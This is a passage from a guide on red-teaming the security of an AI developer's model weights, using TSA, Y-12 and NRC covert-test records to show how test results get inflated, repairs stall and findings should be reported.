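| Objective | Help given | First alarm | First useful response | Who or what noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the stand-in file | Lent staff account | Six days after the account's first misuse | None | An access log that nobody read |
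| Move the file outside Corran's control | None beyond the account | 12 minutes after the transfer began | Connection cut after 55 minutes | A network analyst |
| Reach the sealed box | Lent building pass | 4 minutes after entry | Tester stopped after 20 minutes, before reaching the box | One of the landlord's guards |

The red team achieved two of its three objectives, but the times are more useful than the score. If the file was two terabytes and left at one gigabyte a second, the transfer took about 33 minutes, so the analyst's alarm came early enough but the response came 22 minutes too late. Giving the analyst authority to cut the connection would therefore help more than a better alarm. The failure in the first row needs a different fix, because the log had recorded the misuse but nobody was reading it.

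Corran should also record the attempts nobody noticed. If defenders notice three intrusions after 10, 20 and 30 minutes and never notice a fourth, an average detection time of 20 minutes leaves out the most serious case.

The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) has long experience of such record-keeping. It tests its airport screeners by sending people through checkpoints with hidden weapons and simulated bombs. GAO reviewed these covert tests and observed 26 of them for *Aviation Security* (2019). TSA's headquarters inspectors design a separate form for each scenario, and may note when the tester arrived, whether the X-ray operator stopped the belt, and which brand of machine it was. They decide before the test which results they will exclude, so that nobody can later drop an inconvenient one. When they report a detection rate, they must also give a confidence interval.

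A second TSA programme shows how easily people guess at causes. Its testers had to attribute each failure to a screener's lack of knowledge, lack of skill or failure to take a procedure seriously. GAO found that the testers chose one of the three more often than the others, and those it observed said they picked it by default after ruling out the other two. Corran's testers should write down what happened and decide the cause only after they have replayed the test with the defenders.

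### How results come out too good

Y-12 ran a test in June 2003 to get realistic data for its security plan, but two guards had seen the scenarios in advance. If the site's manager had accepted the guards' four victories, Y-12 would have based its defences on an overestimate of the guards' strength.

Investigators from the DOE Office of Inspector General interviewed more than 30 current and former guards and supervisors for their report of January 2004. Several described other ways the guard force had improved its results over the years. They said that managers replaced scheduled guards with better-prepared ones and kept six or seven extra armed guards on standby, and that some guards disabled the sensors that register a hit. The two employees accused of leaking plans said colleagues could have mistaken ordinary training for a leak, because guards trained hardest at the site's weakest points,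 which the tests also targeted. The investigators asked Y-12 to check whether its earlier judgements of the guards also rested on unreliable tests. Any organisation that discovers a leak should do the same.

The leak of a written test at Y-12 in August 2012 began with people who were supposed to see it. According to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials* (2012), federal inspectors sent the questions and answers by encrypted email to a few "trusted agents" for comment. The company that ran the site forwarded them to a manager at the guard company, which was being tested. Supervisors there soon handed them out as a training aid. The supervisors said they had not noticed the heading that identified the document as a test, but the investigators did not believe them. However, none of the emails had told recipients to limit distribution, and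 federal officials at many sites knew too little about guard work to review such a test themselves. Corran's control team could avoid such a leak by showing test plans to reviewers in person without sending copies.

At airports, smaller lapses had a similar effect. TSA had local officials and headquarters staff run the same scenarios and compared the results. At checkpoints, screeners did better in the local tests, and the gap was larger than TSA considered acceptable. GAO saw some likely reasons for it. At one airport, the official in charge of the tests stood at the checkpoint during them. At another, a screener said colleagues often recognised the test bag because officials kept reusing it. Screeners passed every local test GAO watched, but failed many of the headquarters ones. Meanwhile, TSA was reporting the local results to the White House budget office as a measure of its performance.

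TSA later decided that neither set of results was reliable enough for national analysis. In March 2020 it started a new programme with standard test items and specially trained teams.

Nuclear plants also lost far fewer mock attacks when advance notice let them prepare. To limit preparation, TSA's headquarters inspectors tell an airport's security director about a test only shortly before it starts. They test several checkpoints at once and leave after the first round, because word spreads quickly. Corran could likewise test its office and leased hall on the same night.

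A narrow scope can make results look better without anyone breaking a rule. The officials who ran TSA's local tests chose scenarios mainly by professional judgement and made little use of the agency's risk assessments. A high detection rate might therefore come from testing methods that few attackers would use.

### How good results get wasted

TSA's headquarters inspectors produced sound findings, but the agency was slow to act on them. In 2015 it set up a central process for dealing with vulnerabilities, because nobody had been clearly accountable before. The inspectors submitted nine vulnerabilities to this process that they had found through covert tests, and three of the nine directly concerned checkpoint or baggage screening.

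By September 2018, TSA had closed one of the nine vulnerabilities, two years after the inspectors submitted it. It did so because a policy change had dealt with their interim findings. The other eight had been open for between four months and two and a half years. For three, TSA had taken at least four, five and seven months to name an office responsible for the repair. Officials told GAO that some repairs needed new technology or the agreement of several offices, and that leadership and staff changes had delayed others. TSA had introduced temporary measures for some vulnerabilities, but its process had no deadlines for repairs and no procedure for handling stalled ones.

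GAO had warned of a similar problem in 2008, when it reported that TSA had no systematic way to ensure that it considered its testers' recommendations. TSA had plenty of findings to act on. DHS OIG (2019), the internal watchdog of the Department of Homeland Security, counted 24 reports on TSA since 2014, with 136 recommendations.

TSA rewrote its rules in 2019. It must now name an owner and set out a plan for each vulnerability within 60 days of receiving it. Each vulnerability also has a senior sponsor, managers review progress every quarter, and late repairs are escalated to the agency's leaders. GAO has since closed all nine recommendations it made in 2019. Those recommendations concerned how TSA tests and how it manages repairs, so closing them does not show that TSA repaired the eight vulnerabilities.

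A later case shows that even a better process fails if the right people cannot read the findings. In 2025, the department's inspector general, Joseph Cuffari, ran new covert tests at airports. One finding prompted an urgent letter to the Secretary of Homeland Security on 26 August, according to a senator's statement on Capitol Releases. CBS News' *A security warning, buried* reports that the department then classified a key finding as top secret and restricted it to 13 people, none of them TSA leaders.

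TSA's formal response to the audit was due within 90 days of the final report in November, but TSA had not sent it by March 2026. The secretary had told Congress that the department had carried out all the recommendations, but Cuffari said he had received no evidence of this. The finding had been kept secret from the agency that had to fix the problem.

Military organisations have also had trouble fixing the weaknesses that red teams find. DoD OIG's *Followup Audit on Corrective Actions Taken by DoD Components* (2020) examined how parts of the US Department of Defense had responded to weaknesses found by its cyber red teams. The government's public record still lists four of the audit's recommendations as open. One is for US Southern Command to rank its unfixed vulnerabilities by risk, fix the serious ones immediately and put any it cannot fix on a plan that the command has approved.

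### From a finding to a repair

Before repairing a weakness, Corran should find out whether anyone has already used it, because it would need to know about a real theft immediately. The testers' report shows where to look in the access logs, badge records and camera footage. Finding nothing is only mildly reassuring, since a weakness that let the testers go unnoticed may have done the same for a thief.

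Each finding then needs its own entry in a repair list. This one covers the slow response to the transfer.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Finding | The stand-in file left before anyone cut the connection |
| Owner | The head of infrastructure, who controls the budget and the staff |
| Sponsor | The chief operating officer |
| Deadline | Authority for analysts to disconnect: 7 days. Physical limit on outgoing data: 90 days |
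| Limit until then | No large outgoing transfers from the servers that hold the weights, unless two people approve |
| Expiry of the limit | Day 90, when the sponsor must report to the board |
| Retest | The same transfer, then a different one, at times the analysts do not know |
| Who closes the entry | A board member who does not manage security, after reading the retest results |

The repair's owner has to control the money and people it requires. A security manager who controls neither can only send reminders. If the repair is the landlord's responsibility, someone at Corran still has to be assigned to make sure it gets done.

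The temporary limit has an expiry date because organisations get used to temporary arrangements. Y-12 relied on patrols to make up for broken cameras and sensors, and the DOE Office of Inspector General counted this overreliance among the causes of the 2012 intrusion.

People other than those who made the repair should carry out the retest. If they repeat only the original attempt, they may pass a repair that blocks that attempt and nothing else. One retest may be enough for a lock that either opens or doesn't, but a repair that depends on people needs many more. Even if the helpdesk refused all ten improper requests in a retest after new training, the true success rate of such requests could still be as high as 26 per cent, according to the formula.

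Some weaknesses will take months to repair, and Corran has to decide whether the model can stay at the site in the meantime. If, for example, a thief has a 2 per cent chance each month of finding and using the weakness, the risk over a six-month repair is about 11 per cent (1 − 0.98^6). Corran can only guess the monthly figure, but writing it down forces managers to state the risk they are accepting.

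The NRC can order a nuclear plant to shut down, but no authority can do this at an AI site, so a developer has to decide in advance who can order a shutdown. It should be easier to take a model out of service than to put it back. At Corran, the head of security or the executive on duty could disconnect the servers immediately. Reconnecting them would require approval from the board member who closes repair entries and one other director, neither of whom should be responsible for the model's revenue. If no temporary limit can block a route that the expected attacker could use, Corran should delete the copy of the weights at the end of that route or move it elsewhere. Moving it is also risky, so Corran should plan and rehearse the move before the test.

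### What to tell boards, regulators and the public

The people who must make the repairs should be the first to get the results, as the 13-person distribution list at the Department of Homeland Security shows. Other readers need less technical detail. Corran's board needs to know which assets the team reached, how long the defenders took, what help the testers had and which repairs are late. A regulator would need the same facts, the repair list and enough access to check that the retests took place.

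The public is the hardest audience to report to, and the two main models give it different, incomplete information. The NRC sends Congress a public report and a restricted one each year. The public report for 2025 covers 162 inspections and 64 findings, sorted by subject and seriousness, and gives the outcomes of the mock attacks, while the restricted report has the details of each finding. The NRC also publishes whether an individual plant has a security finding above the lowest grade, but not what the finding is. Readers therefore learn how often plants fail but not how a particular plant failed. They could learn from a DORA attestation that a particular bank had undergone a proper test, and which functions it covered, but not how the bank did.

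Published counts can also mislead. Power Magazine's *Nuclear Power Plant Security Forces Fare Better on Inspections than TSA Agents* compared the NRC's 2014 results with a report that airport screeners had failed 95 per cent of their tests. It acknowledged that the methods differed, but still called the nuclear results reassuring. The two rates are not comparable, because staff at nuclear plants know that a mock attack is coming, while covert airport tests are meant to surprise screeners. A developer that publishes results should state how much notice the defenders had and how much help the testers received.

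An AI developer could combine the two models. Once it had repaired the serious weaknesses, it could publish who ran the test and when, which attacker the testers imitated, whether they tested the building, the network and the staff, and whether they reached any objective. It could also publish how many serious repairs were overdue, without describing them. This information would be of little use to a thief, but it would have given both sides firmer evidence in the argument over the December 2026 ratings of OpenAI and Anthropic.

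The developer should commit to the date and contents of this summary before the test begins. If it published only when the results were good, readers would learn to treat silence as a sign of failure, and a thief could draw the same conclusion while the weakness was still open. A fixed date creates a similar problem if a serious repair is late. The summary could then give the date and scope of the test and hold back all results until a second date, also announced in advance. The developer would have to use the second date routinely, after good tests as well as bad ones, so that the delay did not signal a bad result.
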